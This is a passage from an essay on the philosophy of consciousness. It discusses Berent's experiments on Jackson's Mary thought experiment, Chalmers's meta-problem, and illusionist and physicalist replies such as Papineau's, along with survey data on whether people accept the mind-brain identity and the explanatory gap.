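*The "Hard Problem of Consciousness" Arises from Human Psychology* (Berent, 2023) also reports experiments on how people react to Jackson's story about Mary, who knows all the science of colour but has never seen any. One experiment compared Mary with Susan, a painter with a perfect feel for red who then learns the science. The 57 participants thought that seeing a red rose would transform Mary and show up in a scan of her brain, but they did not think Susan's new knowledge would do either. In another experiment, 29 participants judged that a rose Mary saw clearly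 would be more transformative, and more likely to show up in her brain, than one that flashed by too quickly for her to notice. The more transformative people thought her experience was, the more they expected it to show up in her brain.

Berent argues that if Mary's story impressed people because experience seemed non-physical to them, they should not have expected it to show up in her brain. She traces their reaction to two biases, dualism and *essentialism*. Dualism makes knowledge seem separate from the body. Essentialism is the belief that living things have an inner essence, and because people take that essence to be in the body, a change seems deep to them if it affects the body.

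But a dualist who believes that laws of nature connect experiences with brain states would also expect Mary's experience to show up in a scan. Jackson asked whether Mary learns a fact that the physical facts leave out, not whether the experience transforms her. Berent acknowledges that some of the predictions she tests go beyond anything Chalmers wrote. We can learn something from her experiments about how people think of bodies and minds, but not much about why they find pain hard to explain.

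### The meta-problem and illusionism

The *meta-problem* of consciousness, which Chalmers named in 2018, is the problem of explaining why we think there is a hard problem. Saying and judging things are functions, so a mechanism could explain them. A complete account of the cook's brain should therefore explain why she says that no account of her brain explains her pain. According to *Response to Chalmers’ ‘The Meta-Problem of Consciousness’* (Papineau, 2019), Chalmers favours the solution that when we look inward, our brains represent us as directly in touch with simple properties.

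Papineau is surprised that Chalmers doesn't name a more obvious cause of the puzzlement, which is that nobody can derive the facts about pain from the physical facts. But he thinks Chalmers was right to leave it out. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether pain is the only thing that can't be derived this way, so ordinary people's puzzlement probably doesn't come from noticing that it is.

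The meta-problem is uncomfortable for dualists. If a physical mechanism fully explains why people say that consciousness is non-physical, it would be a strange coincidence if they were also right. Illusionists such as Daniel Dennett, Keith Frankish and François Kammerer conclude that these people are wrong, and that our brains represent experience as having a puzzling character that it doesn't have. We would then only have to explain why C-fibre firing seems to have a painful feel.

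Strong illusionism differs from the tautology objection. Identity theorists say that the painful feel is real and is a brain state, but strong illusionists say that nothing has such a feel, so there is nothing for the brain state to be identical with.

Critics object that pain can't be an illusion like the apparent bend of a straight stick in water, because a burn that seems to hurt does hurt. Papineau calls it absurd to deny that consciousness exists. The illusionist can answer that "seems" refers only to how the cook's brain represents her state, and that this representation makes her wince and judge that she is in pain without any further feeling. This answer is consistent, but most people would apply the same description to the cook's zombie twin, and the cook is unlikely to accept that it fully describes her own case.

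Chalmers also describes weak illusionism, the view that experience exists but lacks some of the properties it seems to have, such as being non-physical. Papineau points out that this is the ordinary physicalism that he and most philosophers of mind accept. Chalmers dismisses it because he thinks the hard problem doesn't depend on the claim that consciousness is non-physical. Papineau replies that Chalmers must mean one of two things by "the hard problem". If he means our intuition that consciousness is something extra, physicalists can say the intuition is mistaken. If he means that we can't derive the facts about pain, they can agree but deny that it matters.

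Chalmers could say that he means neither, and is asking why some physical states hurt. Papineau would answer that only someone with a lingering belief in dualism would keep asking this. But that is his diagnosis, so he can't also use it as a premise.

### Does explaining a question remove it?

Psychologists could presumably explain why children ask why the sky is blue, but the sky's colour would still need explaining. In Carruthers's comparison, people stopped asking why the sun moves across the sky, but only because astronomers had shown that it doesn't, and explaining why it seems to move would not have been enough.

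Similarly, if the cook learned that she would have believed in a gap whether or not there was one, she would lose a reason to believe in it but not gain a reason to think there was none. Berent (2024) argues in *Consciousness isn’t “hard”* that we shouldn't trust these intuitions, because consciousness seems non-physical when people think about zombies and physical when they think about Mary. But Berent concedes that her experiments can't show what consciousness is.

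Papineau accepts the identity because pain has physical effects, and uses psychology only to explain why people who share his reasons are still puzzled. If he is right, people who accept the identity more fully should see less of a gap. In Díaz's last study, the more strongly people agreed that the feeling of pain is just brain activity, the less they agreed that brain activity "cannot explain what is like to feel pain". The correlation was −0.40, which is in the direction Papineau would predict but leaves most of the variation unexplained.

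The average ratings in that study fit Levine's view better. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral, people gave 4.66 to the statement that the feeling of pain is just brain activity, and 4.33 to the statement that brain activity can't explain what pain is like. On average, they leaned slightly towards accepting both the identity and the gap. Some may have been agreeing with whatever they read, since they also gave 4.24 to the statement that brain activity fully explains pain's properties. Papineau could add that people who say they accept the identity may still be dualists without saying so. Testing this would require a measure of unspoken dualism about feelings in particular, which Berent and Sansiveri's sorting task does not provide. If people who showed no such dualism still said that brain activity leaves the feel of pain unexplained, Papineau would need another diagnosis.
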